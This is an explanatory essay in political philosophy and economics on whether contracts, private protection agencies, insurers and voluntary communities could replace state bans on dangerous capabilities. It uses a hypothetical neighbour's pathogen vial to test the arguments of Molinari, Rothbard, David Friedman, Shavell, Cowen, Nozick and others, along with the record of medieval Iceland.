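# Private contracts and voluntary communities as substitutes for state restrictions on dangerous capabilities

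## The proposal and the questions it must answer

Some libertarians hold that people can protect themselves from dangerous weapons and technologies by private agreement, without a state that forbids or licenses anything. They would replace the state with contracts, insurance, firms that sell protection, and communities that people join by consent. The idea dates from the mid-nineteenth century, and its best-known modern statements come from the early 1970s. Critics answer that a contract binds only the people who sign it, while some harms reach everyone.

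A simple example shows where the two sides disagree. In this example, every resident of a town signs a contract promising not to keep a certain dangerous pathogen and agreeing to let an inspector into their house and laboratory. Anyone who breaks the promise pays a penalty or leaves. A neighbour just outside the town boundary has not signed, and he keeps a vial of the pathogen in his freezer. He may be a careful researcher, but the townspeople cannot find out because he has given nobody a right to inspect. If the vial breaks, the disease will spread through the town just as it would if he were a member.

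The pathogen is a dangerous capability, meaning a weapon, technology or skill that one person or a small group could use to harm very many people. Governments usually respond to such capabilities with a state restriction, which is a ban, licence or inspection duty that the state enforces on everyone in its territory, whether or not they consent. The town is a voluntary community, whose rules bind members because each has agreed to them and may leave. The neighbour is an outsider to the town's contract, whether or not he has heard of it and however far away he lives.

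### Who proposed private protection, and why

Gustave de Molinari, a Belgian-born economist who worked in Paris, made the case first. The economists around him agreed that free competition serves buyers best because it lowers prices, but they left security to the state. Molinari rejected this exception in *The Production of Security* (1849). He argued that if competition serves the buyers of every other commodity, it also serves the buyers of security, so no government should have the right to stop a rival from competing with it or to make people buy protection from it alone.

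Molinari's customer shops for protection as he would for anything else. The seller charges a regular fee, sets penalties that the customer accepts for any offence he commits himself, and imposes "certain inconveniences" that make offenders easier to find. The town's inspection clause plausibly descends from these inconveniences, though Molinari had in mind finding a culprit after a crime, whereas the town's inspector looks for a vial before anyone has fallen ill. A customer who dislikes the terms can try another seller or do without. Molinari wanted customers to have that freedom, but it also leaves the neighbour outside the contract.

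The philosopher Roderick Long, in Liberty Fund's *Gustave de Molinari's Legacy for Liberty* (2013), credits Molinari with the first account of how a market could supply security, but finds that he wrote disappointingly little about how it would supply the legal rules themselves. The gap hardly matters for theft, which nearly everyone agrees is an offence. But somebody has to decide whether merely keeping the vial is an offence, and a firm that protects the neighbour could decide differently from the town.

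Molinari's colleagues did not accept his proposal. The American economist Murray Rothbard recounts in his preface to a modern edition of *The Production of Security* that one of them, Charles Dunoyer, thought it most prudent to leave force to the state. The proposal found a larger audience more than a century later, when Morris and Linda Tannehill's *The Market for Liberty* (1970) and then Rothbard's *For a New Liberty* (1973) developed it into a full programme for a society without a state.

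Their reasons were moral as well as economic. Rothbard considered taxation robbery because the government is the only institution that gets its income by coercion. On that view, a state that only guarded people against epidemics would still be funded with stolen money. He expected private protection agencies to take over the work, selling their clients defence, investigation and the enforcement of their rights. He thought many of them would be insurance companies, since an insurer that pays the victims of crime saves money whenever it prevents a crime.

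Other libertarians would keep a minimal or "night watchman" state, confined to police, courts and defence. The novelist Ayn Rand took this position, and the Tannehills wrote against her. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that such a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. A minimal state can enforce its judgments on everyone in its territory, which the town's contract cannot do. But if it may act only against force and threats of force, its officers still have to decide whether a vial in a freezer is a threat.

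### The non-aggression principle

Both camps usually start from the non-aggression principle, the rule that force may be used only against those who start or threaten force. A shopkeeper may use force against a robber, but not against a rival who undercuts her prices. The Tannehills allow no exceptions and hold that no person, gang or government may use even the slightest force against someone who has not initiated it. They count fraud as a substitute for force.

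It is much less clear how the principle applies to the neighbour than to the robber. If a threat requires some sign that he means harm, the town must wait, because he has given none. If any activity that puts others at risk counts as a threat, the principle forbids driving a car, keeping a gas cylinder in the shed, and a large part of ordinary life. A libertarian who wants to forbid the vial but allow the gas cylinder needs a line between them, based on the size of the possible harm or its likelihood, and the principle as the Tannehills state it does not supply one.

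Rothbard makes the difficulty worse with a procedural rule that nobody may use physical force against a person before a court has convicted them. Police who break this rule are liable as aggressors if the person turns out to be innocent. He would not let even a court compel a suspect to appear. The rule is strict but makes sense for burglary, because a court can try the thief later and order the goods returned. But if the town's guards force the freezer open and find soup, they have committed a crime, and if they wait until they have grounds to convict the neighbour, the outbreak may happen first.

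It also matters why a given libertarian accepts the principle. Some accept it because they expect a free society to turn out better than the alternatives, and they can in theory make an exception for a vial that might kill a city. Rothbard rejected this reasoning. He imagined a society that believes redheads are agents of the Devil and enjoys executing the few it finds. Someone who only adds up consequences might approve if the crowd's pleasure were large enough, he wrote, while a believer in natural rights would refuse however large it was. The example is a good argument against mob killing, but the same reasoning makes it harder to justify restricting the neighbour. A person who will not let the majority's pleasure count against a redhead's rights cannot simply let the majority's danger count against the neighbour's. He has to show that the neighbour has already violated somebody's rights.

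The town can refuse to deal with the neighbour without using force. The Tannehills, who did not promise a utopia and expected some people always to behave as brutes, relied heavily on this check. They argued that free people will not deal with those who are dangerous to their business partners. Shops, insurers and the owners of private roads could all turn him away. This puts real pressure on a man who needs groceries and whose freezer everybody knows about, but little on one who has stocked up or told no one.

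### Spillovers, public goods and free riding

Economists call the neighbour's effect on the town a spillover, or externality, meaning a harm or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the activity or contract that produces it, as when smoke from a factory dirties the washing next door. Milton Friedman, who favoured free markets as a general tendency, accepted some state action on these grounds, which he called "neighborhood effects". Rothbard listed this among the exceptions by which he thought Friedman had given up the free-market principle.

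Contracts can deal with many spillovers. A factory owner can pay the household next door to put up with pollution, or the household can pay the owner to fit a filter. Such deals get harder to make as more people are affected. A pathogen may affect everybody, and most people will not know it exists until it escapes.

Protection from the pathogen is a public good, meaning that nobody can be shut out of its benefits, so each person is tempted to let others pay for it. A dyke, for example, keeps every house behind it dry, including those whose owners contributed nothing. If enough households free ride in this way, the dyke is too low. Likewise, the town's inspections make an outbreak less likely even for a neighbour who pays no fee and puts up with no inspector. He can value that protection highly and still have no selfish reason to sign.

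The townspeople might offer him money for the vial. That would respect everyone's rights, and it might well cost far less than an epidemic. But each townsperson or insurer would prefer that someone else pay, and a town known to pay for vials gives people a reason to acquire them.

### Preventing a harm and paying for it afterwards

Even if nobody may search the neighbour's freezer, the neighbour can still be held liable for harm caused by what comes out of it. Much of private law lets people act as they choose but requires those who injure others to pay compensation. The prospect of paying is supposed to make people careful beforehand, without the need for an inspector. Under preventive rules, someone instead sets the precautions in advance and enforces them whether or not an accident ever happens.

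*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, identifies four things on which the choice between liability and regulation depends: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether he might never face a suit, and what each system costs to run. The first often favours liability, since a laboratory usually knows its own work better than an official does. The second and third favour regulation, and both apply to the vial. An outbreak could cost far more than the vial's owner has, and investigators may never trace it to his freezer. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) finds that regulators also get risks wrong because they lack knowledge, and that using both methods generally works better than using either alone.

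Inability to pay is the most damaging of these problems for a system that rests on compensation. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) is the standard treatment. A person or firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay for the harm it may cause, and so is not deterred by having to pay. In Shavell's example, someone who owns $30,000 will treat a $100,000 accident the same as a $30,000 one, because he loses everything in either case.

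The effect becomes extreme with larger sums. Suppose a firm with $10 million runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing a loss of $100 billion. The expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the loss, is $100 million. The firm can lose only its $10 million, so its own expected loss is $10,000. A safety measure that halves the risk is worth $50 million to society but $5,000 to the firm. If the measure costs $6,000, a firm that considers only its own finances will reject it.

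Shavell's model generalises this. Let *x* be what an injurer spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *L* the loss. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*L* is as small as possible. An injurer who is indifferent to risk and whose assets *y* are less than *L* will instead minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. For the firm above, *y* is one ten-thousandth of *L*, so the firm saves only one ten-thousandth of the expected harm it prevents by taking more care. The same gap distorts the decision to start the activity. The firm will go ahead if it expects to earn a little over $10,000 after its other costs, although the expected harm is $100 million.

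A court could reduce this problem by holding the firm liable only if it was negligent. Shavell shows that this rule gives a stronger incentive to take care, because an injurer who takes proper care owes nothing. But the rule fails when the injurer's assets are small enough. The firm in the example saves at most $10,000 in expected payments by being careful, so if proper care costs $50,000, it won't take it.

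Libertarians usually propose insurance, but it meets the same obstacle. If the man with $30,000 buys full cover for a $100,000 loss, 70 per cent of his premium pays for damage he would never have had to pay for. For the firm with $10 million, the share is 99.99 per cent. A fair premium, equal to the expected payout, would be $100 million, or ten times the firm's assets. Shavell found that injurers who are indifferent to risk buy no cover when the harm exceeds their assets, and that even cautious ones buy none if their wealth is below a certain level.

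Requiring people who engage in a dangerous activity to buy liability insurance would make them bear the activity's expected cost, and many would rightly give it up. Whether the rest would be careful depends on how well the insurer can observe their precautions. Shavell imagines an electric utility worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may train them less than it would with its own $200 million at stake. An insurer can avoid this problem if it can inspect the plant and adjust the premium, which is why much of the case for private protection depends on inspection.

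Shavell considers other remedies: a minimum level of assets, liability for parent companies and others who control the injurer, direct safety rules, and criminal penalties, which can deter people who have no money to lose. Victims can also insure themselves, which compensates them if their insurer survives the disaster but gives the injurer no reason to be careful. A voluntary community could write most of these remedies into its contract and enforce them against its own members, but it could enforce them against the neighbour only if he signed the contract or if it had power over him without his signature.

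Any private substitute for a state restriction has to answer four questions. Whom does it bind, and can the person most likely to cause harm stay out? Does it act before the harm occurs, or only require compensation afterwards? Can anyone, whether the injurer, an insurer or a pool of firms, pay for the worst outcome? Who can use force to uphold it when somebody refuses an inspection?

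## Competing protection agencies and the record of medieval Iceland

In *The Machinery of Freedom*, the economist David Friedman (1995) proposes leaving the use of force to competing protection agencies, which would settle disputes between them by arbitration. The book first appeared in 1973, the same year as Rothbard's *For a New Liberty*. Friedman's argument relies less on natural rights than Rothbard's and more on what such agencies would find profitable.

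### A stolen television

In Friedman's best-known example, he comes home to find his television missing and calls his protection agency, Tannahelp. The agency's automatic camera has photographed a man named Joe Bock carrying the television out the door. An agent asks Bock to return it and pay ten dollars for the trouble of finding him. Bock denies everything. The agent warns him that six large employees will collect the television in the morning, and Bock answers that he has an agency too, Dawn Defense, whose contract obliges it to protect him from men who break into his house.

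If Tannahelp sends six men and Dawn sends eight, there will be a fight. Whoever wins, both firms will have spent money and may have to pay higher wages to staff who now risk injury. Their prices will rise, and a third firm that wants to enter the area will take their customers. So the Tannahelp agent telephones his counterpart at Dawn and proposes a reputable local arbitrator. If the arbitrator clears Bock, Tannahelp will compensate him and his agency. If the arbitrator finds him guilty, Dawn will stand aside while Tannahelp fetches the set.

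Friedman calls this a makeshift arrangement. Established agencies would choose a court in advance for each pair of firms, since a murderer who could choose after the crime would insist on a lenient judge. Their choice of court would also determine the law. In his example, two agencies disagree about capital punishment. A court that executes murderers is worth $20,000 a year to the clients of one agency, and a court that does not is worth $40,000 to the clients of the other. The agency opposed to executions pays its rival $30,000 a year to accept its preferred court, raises its own charges by $35,000, and keeps the extra $5,000. The rival cuts its charges by $25,000 and also keeps $5,000, and its clients prefer the discount to the court they gave up.

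Rothbard wanted all courts to apply one libertarian code rather than leave the content of the law to such bargains, and he proposed that a verdict become final once any two courts agreed on it. Econlib (2009) separates his answer for honest disagreements from his answer for "outlaw protectors". He thought honest disagreements would seldom turn violent because customers want quiet protection and wars are bad for business. He relied on the other agencies and their customers to resist an agency that took to robbery.

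Friedman expects the honest agencies to win because stolen goods are usually worth less to the thief than to the owner, so victims will pay more for protection than thieves will pay for the chance to steal. An agency that protected criminals by refusing all arbitration would therefore have less money than the agencies it had to fight.

The Slate Star Codex review of the book questions whether the cost of fighting would keep the peace so reliably. An agency that seems a little crazy and willing to start an unprofitable war may win concessions from a calmer rival. States also have good financial reasons to avoid war, but they sometimes fight anyway. The danger grows if the agency's client owns a dangerous weapon rather than a television, since Dawn would not need eight men if Bock could credibly threaten to release a pathogen.

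The victim in Friedman's example also has an easier case because he knows that he has lost something, a camera has identified the culprit, and the television has a price. None of this is true of the neighbour's vial before an outbreak.

### Limits on what a client may own

Friedman's bargaining between agencies offers a way to apply the town's rule to a neighbour who refuses to sign its contract. Suppose he buys protection from Dawn, and the townspeople buy theirs from Tannahelp. Tannahelp could pay Dawn to accept a court that treats keeping the pathogen as an offence. Dawn would then stop defending the neighbour's freezer, so his choice of agency would expose him to a rule he never agreed to.

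Friedman accepts that markets could produce prohibitions of this kind, using heroin as his example. He estimates that American addicts would pay $2 billion a year or more to keep the drug legal, and that matching this would cost everyone else about ten dollars a head. A local ban would be cheap in places with few addicts. In New York, outbidding the 100,000 addicts would cost each of the 8 million other residents more than $100. He therefore expects heroin to be illegal in most places and legal in New York.

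A patchwork of rules may be tolerable for heroin, since a user in New York does little harm to a non-user in Kansas. For a pathogen it is close to useless, because an outbreak in one permissive district can spread to all the others. The town needs every agency to agree to a ban, because its neighbour can hire any agency that refuses. Friedman guesses that a territory the size of the United States would have closer to 10,000 agencies than three. Ten thousand agencies could form almost 50 million pairs, though he expects many of them to share courts. Even so, an agency that held out could charge a great deal for its consent. Every other agency would gain from the deal but would prefer that someone else pay for it.

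In *Chaos Theory* (2010), the economist Robert Murphy relies on insurers instead. In his proposal, people would accept most of their legal duties by contract, as employees, tenants, customers or visitors. An insurer would guarantee each person's promises and pay damages at once if the client stole or killed. Murphy calculates that if an ordinary client has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone in the next year and the standard damages are $10 million, the insurer needs to charge about $10.

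An insurer with money at stake has reason to monitor its clients. In Murphy's example of air travel, the insurer that backs an airline's promise to compensate passengers' families hires inspectors, keeps maintenance records and insists on a screening process for pilots. An insurer could similarly forbid a laboratory to keep certain pathogens, require two people to be present whenever anyone opens the freezer, and reserve the right to make unannounced visits. The laboratory would accept limits on what it owned because it could not get insurance otherwise.

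A very large harm is much harder to insure. If a client has the same one-in-a-million chance of releasing something that would kill a million people, Murphy's damages come to $10 trillion and the fair premium to $10 million a year. Like Shavell's judgment-proof firm, an insurer that could pay only a fraction of those damages would have too little of its own money at risk to have reason to charge the full premium or inspect as carefully as it should.

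Murphy expects few people to go without insurance, because the uninsured would struggle to find work, get a loan or enter many residential and commercial areas. His scheme also allows force against a fugitive without breaching consent. Every place belongs to somebody, so a cinema owner, for example, can admit people on condition that armed men may remove anyone whom a reputable arbitrator has convicted. The neighbour, however, is on his own land, where he has accepted no such condition, and Murphy's detectives pursue people who have already committed a serious crime.

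The economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe develops the insurer's role further in *The Private Production of Defense*, an essay largely about defence against hostile states. He starts from the principle that an insurer can pool only risks that its clients do not control. It can cover accidental house fires, but a man who picks fights brings retaliation on himself, and other clients will not want to pay for it. Hoppe's insurers therefore exclude aggression and provocation from their cover, and they refuse or drop clients who engage in either. He expects them to offer lower premiums to clients who keep guns rather than disarm everyone, because an armed household is harder to rob.

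Such an insurer would have reason to object to the vial if other people knew about it and felt threatened, because the neighbour would then look like a provocative client. A vial kept secretly provokes nobody, and the insurer learns of it only by inspecting. If the insurer drops the neighbour, he still has the vial, and the insurer loses its right to visit him.

Robin Hanson, another economist, would close this gap by requiring every person to have a private backer, which he calls a voucher, who would pay the fine whenever a court found that person guilty of a crime. Backer and client would settle the rest by contract, including the client's punishment. The client might accept a curfew, a tracking device or searches of his home in return for a lower premium, or pay more for greater privacy. Because backers would compete to find cheap ways of preventing crime, a careful backer would want to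 know about the freezer before agreeing to cover its owner.

Hanson's scheme covers everyone only because it makes having a backer compulsory. The neighbour may choose only who backs him and on what terms. Public authority also sets the fines, and someone has to find people who have no backer and decide what happens to them. The scheme is therefore a state restriction that lets private firms choose the precautions. It might suit dangerous capabilities better than detailed official rules, provided that backers could pay for the worst case, but it gives up the claim that contracts can control these capabilities without compulsion.

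### Iceland from about 930 to 1262

Medieval Iceland is the favourite historical example of people who think law can exist without a state. Friedman's *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* introduced it to economists in 1979. Icelanders had courts and a national assembly, the Althing, but no king, army or police. The only salaried public official was the Lawspeaker, who recited the law.

The nearest thing to a protection agency was a chieftain, or *goði*. The law fixed the number of chieftaincies at 36, and later at 39 after a reform in the 960s. Each was private property that its holder could sell, share or bequeath, and it carried a seat in the assembly that made the law. A farmer could choose any chieftain in his quarter of the country, and could leave one who served him badly for another. But the law required every householder to follow a chieftain, so the Icelanders, like Hanson,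 made membership itself compulsory.

A person who suffered a wrong had to pursue it himself. An article in Mises Daily describes private courts to which each side named half the judges after the offence. Friedman's agencies, by contrast, choose their court beforehand. Higher courts took the cases that the private courts did not settle. Killing was a civil offence, and the killer paid a fine to the victim's family. If he refused to pay, a court could declare him an outlaw. Anyone could then kill him without penalty, and anyone who sheltered him committed an offence.

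A poor farmer in medieval Iceland might win his case but be too weak to collect. The law let him transfer his claim to someone stronger, who could prosecute and keep some or all of the proceeds. This resembled debt collection, except that the claim could be for the killing of a brother. Friedman thought it answered the usual complaint that private enforcement leaves the poor unprotected, because attackers had reason to fear even a weak victim if he could sell his claim to a powerful man.

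The system could handle these harms because each had a specific victim, a culprit people could usually name, and a price in silver. The law reinforced this by treating a secret killing as far worse than an announced one. When a claim belongs to one family, that family, or whoever buys the claim, has a reason to pursue it. But a neighbour's vial of pathogen gives nobody a claim to pursue or sell before it leaks. After an epidemic, there might be thousands of claims against a man who could pay almost none of them and might be dead himself.

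Iceland also differed from Friedman's model in having a single body of law. Its chieftains competed for followers but could not offer them rival criminal codes, and the Althing's decisions bound even farmers who disagreed with them. Włodzimierz Gogłoza, in a critique of anarchist accounts of the period, describes Iceland as "a pre-state society" with private lawmaking and enforcement (*Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*). Enforcement was certainly private, but Iceland is weaker evidence that people can manage without a common lawmaker.

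Private enforcement does not seem to have made medieval Icelanders unusually poor. In *Are Anarcho-Capitalists Insane?*, Geloso and Leeson compare them with other medieval Europeans and stress that their data are sparse. Icelandic skeletons indicate average heights of about 172 to 175 centimetres, close to or above most of the northern European samples except the Swedish, although one of the Icelandic samples contains only six people. An English labourer earned more than six times as much silver as an Icelandic man, but goods cost more in England and the labourer owed a quarter to a half of his output to his lord. After those payments, the Icelander's wage bought more wool and fish, and less butter and cheese. Iceland's population stopped growing after 1100 while those of Britain, France and Germany kept rising, which Geloso and Leeson think may reflect Iceland's distance from the trade boom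 of the period.

Iceland was also small. Geloso and Leeson cite estimates of 70,000 to 100,000 people around 1100. A post on Econlib (2007) endorses the economist Dani Rodrik's view that voluntary solutions to public goods problems do not scale. The post discusses international business as a possible counterexample, since strangers trade across borders without a world government, but says that much of this trade probably depends on national courts. Iceland did without such state backing for more than three centuries, in a society where a man's reputation could follow him from farm to farm.

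### The end of the commonwealth

By the early thirteenth century a handful of families had bought, inherited or seized most of the chieftaincies. They fought one another for roughly fifty years, a period Icelanders call the Age of the Sturlungs after one of the families. In 1262 the Icelanders began to accept the Norwegian king's rule and agreed to pay him tax, and the commonwealth ended.

Friedman estimated that about 350 people died in these conflicts, in battle or by execution. That is around seven a year, or one in 10,000 of the population, which he compared with the American rate of murder and manslaughter when he wrote. His comparison helps correct the picture of stateless society as a massacre, but the death rate also reflects the weapons available. The bloodiest battle of the period, at Haugsnes in 1246, killed about a hundred men, and killing them took hundreds of others. If each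 person in these quarrels had been able to kill thousands, the death rate would have been much higher.

Friedman argued that the commonwealth collapsed mainly because wealth, and therefore power, had become more concentrated, and because the foreign idea of kingship had given ambitious chieftains something to fight for. King Haakon IV of Norway encouraged them by taking leading chieftains into his service. According to the historical work that Geloso and Leeson cite, wealth inequality seems to have grown only in the commonwealth's final years, which fits Friedman's first reason.

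The economist Birgir Solvason and the philosopher Roderick Long put more of the blame on the tithe, a compulsory church tax introduced in the 1090s, which they think damaged a market that had been working. Much of the money went to the landowners on whose farms the churches stood. Many of them were chieftains, who now had an income that did not depend on keeping their followers satisfied. Because the number of chieftaincies was fixed, a newcomer could not easily set up as a rival and offer better terms.

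These explanations are compatible and hard to separate with one case, but they have different implications for the proposal. If the tithe was the cause, a society that avoided compulsory payments might last longer. If wealth would have concentrated anyway, the tithe only sped up the process, and competing agencies have a weakness of their own. In all the accounts, followers eventually lost the power to discipline their protectors by leaving them. An insurer whose customers had lost that power would have little reason to inspect its more powerful clients, however dangerous their possessions.

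### Cooperation and collusion

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made the possibility of such concentration a general objection in *Law as a Public Good* (1992). Protection agencies, unlike supermarkets, must deal with one another to compete, because an agency is of little use to its clients if other agencies ignore its decisions. Cowen therefore calls protection a network industry. Caplan's *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (1993) compares it with credit cards, where a bank needs access to a network such as Visa before its card is worth carrying.

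An ordinary cartel's agreement to raise prices tends to fail because each member gains by cheating or because a new firm undercuts them all. A network of protection agencies can expel cheats and refuse to admit newcomers, leaving both unable to offer customers a peaceful settlement of disputes. The agencies could then divide the country into exclusive territories and charge whatever they liked. A firm that has the only armed force in its territory and collects payments that nobody can refuse is effectively a state. Nozick's minimal state also grows out of protection agencies, but Cowen's agencies have no reason to respect anyone's rights as they become a state.

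In *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, Cowen considers an outlaw firm that promises never to surrender a guilty client. Friedman had expected such firms to lose customers, but Cowen doubts this because some people would pay well for that promise. He thinks the firm would fail only if the other agencies used force against it or refused all dealings with it, and that they could use the same measures against an honest firm that undercut their prices.

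Friedman's 10,000 agencies do not reassure Cowen, because the United States already has many police forces and local governments, and they cooperate. He thinks the number that matters is how many independent bodies can give a final ruling. Many small agencies might produce many small governments, which would merge over time. Cowen's rejoinder ends with "guarded pessimism" about stability, whereas Friedman had ended his discussion with "guarded optimism".

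The best reply distinguishes between two kinds of boycott. Caplan calls a boycott self-interested if each participant would join it without being pressed to. Agencies have their own reason to avoid murderers and cheats, since dealing with them is likely to get an agency's own people robbed or killed. A boycott of a firm for charging low prices is altruistic in his sense, because each participant gives up a profitable trade for the benefit of the industry. Agencies could therefore shut out violent firms without being able to hold a cartel together. *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (Caplan and Stringham 2003) develops this as a difference between self-enforcing and non-self-enforcing cooperation. Drivers keep to the agreed side of the road because nobody gains by being the only one to switch, whereas every member of a price cartel is tempted to cheat.

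The distinction answers Cowen well for murderers and thieves, but much less well for the neighbour, who is honest, pays his bills and is pleasant to deal with. An agency that takes him as a client earns a fee and bears only a small share of the risk, which falls on everyone within reach of an outbreak. Refusing him means giving up a profitable trade for the general good, so a boycott over the vial is altruistic in Caplan's sense and, by his own argument, only a strong network could sustain it.

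Caplan thought that the protection industry would be a weak network, and he saw this as an advantage because it makes a national cartel less likely. Most crime is local, so twenty firms in Los Angeles might have many disputes with one another but few with firms in Boston. The firms would also earn money from patrols and guarding buildings, even if a network expelled them. A pathogen, though, can travel from Los Angeles to Boston in an afternoon, and a local network in Boston would have no means of getting a freezer in Los Angeles inspected. A network wide and strong enough to do so would also be better able to exclude competitors.

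Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, answered Caplan and Stringham by examining what arbitration requires. They model a dispute over a stolen television between two agencies, Able and Baker, one representing the victim and the other the thief. Each agency can press its client's case by force or yield. Each does best if it presses and the other yields, and worst if both press, because then they fight. If either agency expects the other to press, its best choice is to yield. The model therefore has two stable outcomes, both peaceful, and in one of them the victim's agency yields and the thief keeps the television.

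An arbitrator can help by telling the agencies, based on the evidence, which of them should yield. But they can still ignore him, and they need considerable organisation to enforce his rulings. Somebody must choose the arbitrators, decide which agencies belong, and punish a member that defies a ruling. Once the members can do this, they can also vote not to arbitrate with a new firm, which Cowen and Sutter call Young Guns. The new firm must then fight over every dispute or fail its clients. A member that made a private deal with Young Guns would risk expulsion, and a member that backed down might lose customers to tougher members.

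They accept that fixing prices takes more cooperation than this and might not happen at once. They argue that barriers to entry come first, and that the temptation to undercut disappears once a core group can tax. They add that a large majority of members could force a minority to change its laws. In their example, one agency lets its customers grow and use drugs, and the others threaten to expel it unless it bans the drugs.

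Cowen and Sutter offer the drug ban as a warning, but a town worried about pathogens would want this power. If two-thirds of the agencies could compel the rest to outlaw the pathogens, the neighbour could not turn to a more permissive firm. He would also have had no say in the decision, and the agencies could use the same vote to ban a religion or a cheaper competitor. Cowen and Sutter (1999) had already argued more generally, in *The Costs of Cooperation*, that the conditions which support public goods also support business cartels and racial discrimination.

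Historical examples support both sides. In the nineteenth century the Suffolk Bank of Boston ran a clearing system whose member banks resented its high-handed manner. When a rival opened in 1858, many of them left for it, as Caplan and Stringham recount in a passage that Austrian Capital Theory quotes. Cowen and Sutter point to the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which American colleges formed in the early 1900s to reduce violence in football. It later limited what colleges could give their players, and in 1952 it approved punishments for colleges that paid them more. Medieval merchant guilds first organised boycotts of princes who robbed traders, but many later restricted who could trade.

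These cases suggest only that a network can become a cartel. Members could leave the Suffolk system because they had an alternative and the bank could not use armed force to stop them. A protection network has armed force, which makes it more capable of restraining an outsider but also harder to leave.

### Whether a state would return anyway

Randall Holcombe, an economist who shares much of the libertarian suspicion of government, argues in *Government: Unnecessary but Inevitable* (2004) that governments arise because people with superior force can take what others produce, not because people need them to supply public goods. Those with superior force gain more by ruling and taking a regular share than by taking everything once. He concludes that a society without a government will acquire one, imposed either by outsiders or by its own protection agencies. He advises people to set up a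 limited government of their own before somebody imposes a worse one.

Peter Leeson and Edward Stringham replied in *Is Government Inevitable?* (2005) by pointing to societies that lived without an effective state for long periods, including medieval Iceland and Somalia after its government collapsed in 1991. Conquest costs money, and a poor or scattered population may not be worth the expense. They also find a tension in Holcombe's advice. People strong enough to create a government and keep it limited may be strong enough to prevent one from forming, and it is hard to see how people too weak to stop predators would restrain the officials of their new government.

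The reply seriously weakens the claim of inevitability, at least over any period that a person might plan for, since Iceland's 332 years are longer than the United States has existed. But the commonwealth ended under a king, and Cowen and Sutter can fairly ask why nearly every modern industrial society has a government. Stringham and Jeffrey Rogers Hummel take up this question for the other side in *If a Pure Market Economy Is So Good, Why Doesn't It Exist?*, published in Mises Daily. They argue that people's preferences can change as well as their incentives, so a population that no longer regarded rulers as legitimate could be much harder to rule.

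Even if Leeson and Stringham are entirely right, the town's problem with the neighbour remains largely unsolved. They are concerned with keeping out would-be rulers, who have to gather men, arm them and collect payments, all of which their neighbours can see in time to resist. The man with the vial needs no followers and collects no payments. If Holcombe is right, the town would benefit only by luck, since a government founded by the strongest gang would have the force to open the freezer but might keep the contents for itself.

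## Nozick on people who refuse to join

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick tried to show that a minimal state could grow out of protection agencies without violating anyone's rights. His hardest case is the "independent", who joins no agency and enforces his own rights as he sees fit. Nozick worries that the independent will punish an innocent person or punish a guilty one too harshly. The town's neighbour raises a different worry, but Nozick's answer rests on a general account of risk that applies to both.

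### From protection agencies to a state

Nozick starts from John Locke's state of nature, a condition without government in which people have rights to life, liberty and property and may punish anyone who violates those rights. His argument in chapters 2 to 5 has four steps.

1. People form mutual protection associations, whose members answer one another's calls for help. This is tiresome, because everyone is always on call and a quarrelsome member can summon the rest over nothing. People therefore start to hire professionals, and agencies sell protection.
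2. One agency becomes dominant in each territory. Rival agencies fight until one wins, settle into separate areas, or agree on a common court, in which case Nozick treats them as one system. He expects customers to desert the weaker agencies, since the value of protection depends on how strong everyone else's is.
3. The dominant agency restrains independents. Anyone may resist punishment by a procedure that is unreliable or that nobody has shown to be reliable. Clients pass this right to their agency, which announces that it will punish anyone who uses such a procedure on them, even if the client turns out to be guilty. Everybody has the same right, but only the dominant agency is strong enough to act on its own judgement against all comers. Nozick calls the result an ultraminimal state, because it controls the use of force but protects only those who pay.
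4. The agency compensates the people it restrains. An independent who may not punish the agency's clients cannot deter them from harming him. The agency can usually make up for this most cheaply by protecting him against its own clients, at a reduced price if he cannot afford the full one. Nozick considers an agency that does this a minimal state.

Nozick insists that the dominant agency has no rights beyond those its clients had as individuals. This rules out letting the town vote on the vial, because a thousand residents together have no more right to open the freezer than one person living alone beside it would have.

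Nozick also rejects an easier argument for binding the neighbour, the principle of fairness proposed by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Under this principle, people who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe the others their share of the effort. The neighbour benefits from the town's inspections, so he might owe it an inspection of his own. Nozick imagines a neighbourhood in which you and 364 other adults are each assigned a day to run a public address system. When your turn comes, you have enjoyed some of the broadcasts, but you would rather have had none than give up a day. Nozick thinks you owe nothing, because other people cannot place you under an obligation by starting a scheme you never asked for.

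Nozick recognises that rejecting the principle of fairness leaves the free-rider problem unsolved. Without that principle, the only justification left for restraining a neighbour who refuses to join is the danger he poses.

### Why paying the victims is not enough

In chapter 4 Nozick asks why a society should forbid any act if whoever does it fully compensates the victims. Compensation is full, as he defines it, when it leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. If this were always enough, the neighbour could keep his vial as long as he could fully compensate the victims of an outbreak.

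Nozick's most original answer is that a society may forbid some attacks, even if the attackers would compensate their victims, because allowing such attacks makes people afraid. A man who hears that somebody slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the victim was lucky. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I will pay you $2,000," he will spend the month afraid. The attacker can compensate the people he attacks, including for their fear beforehand, but nobody compensates the people who feared an attack that never came. Their fear comes from living under a system that allows such attacks. Other losses do not frighten people in this way, such as when someone knows that a stranger may take his car next month and will pay for all the inconvenience.

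The argument applies to a secret vial better than Hoppe's rule against provocative clients does. Townspeople who have never heard of a particular vial can still fear living in a place where anyone may keep one. Nozick considers whether an attacker could avoid causing this fear by bribing his victims to keep quiet, and concludes that secrecy would make it worse, since nobody could then estimate his own danger. He also admits that people who grew up among random attacks might learn to tolerate them. A ban justified by fear would then lose its justification, even though the danger was the same.

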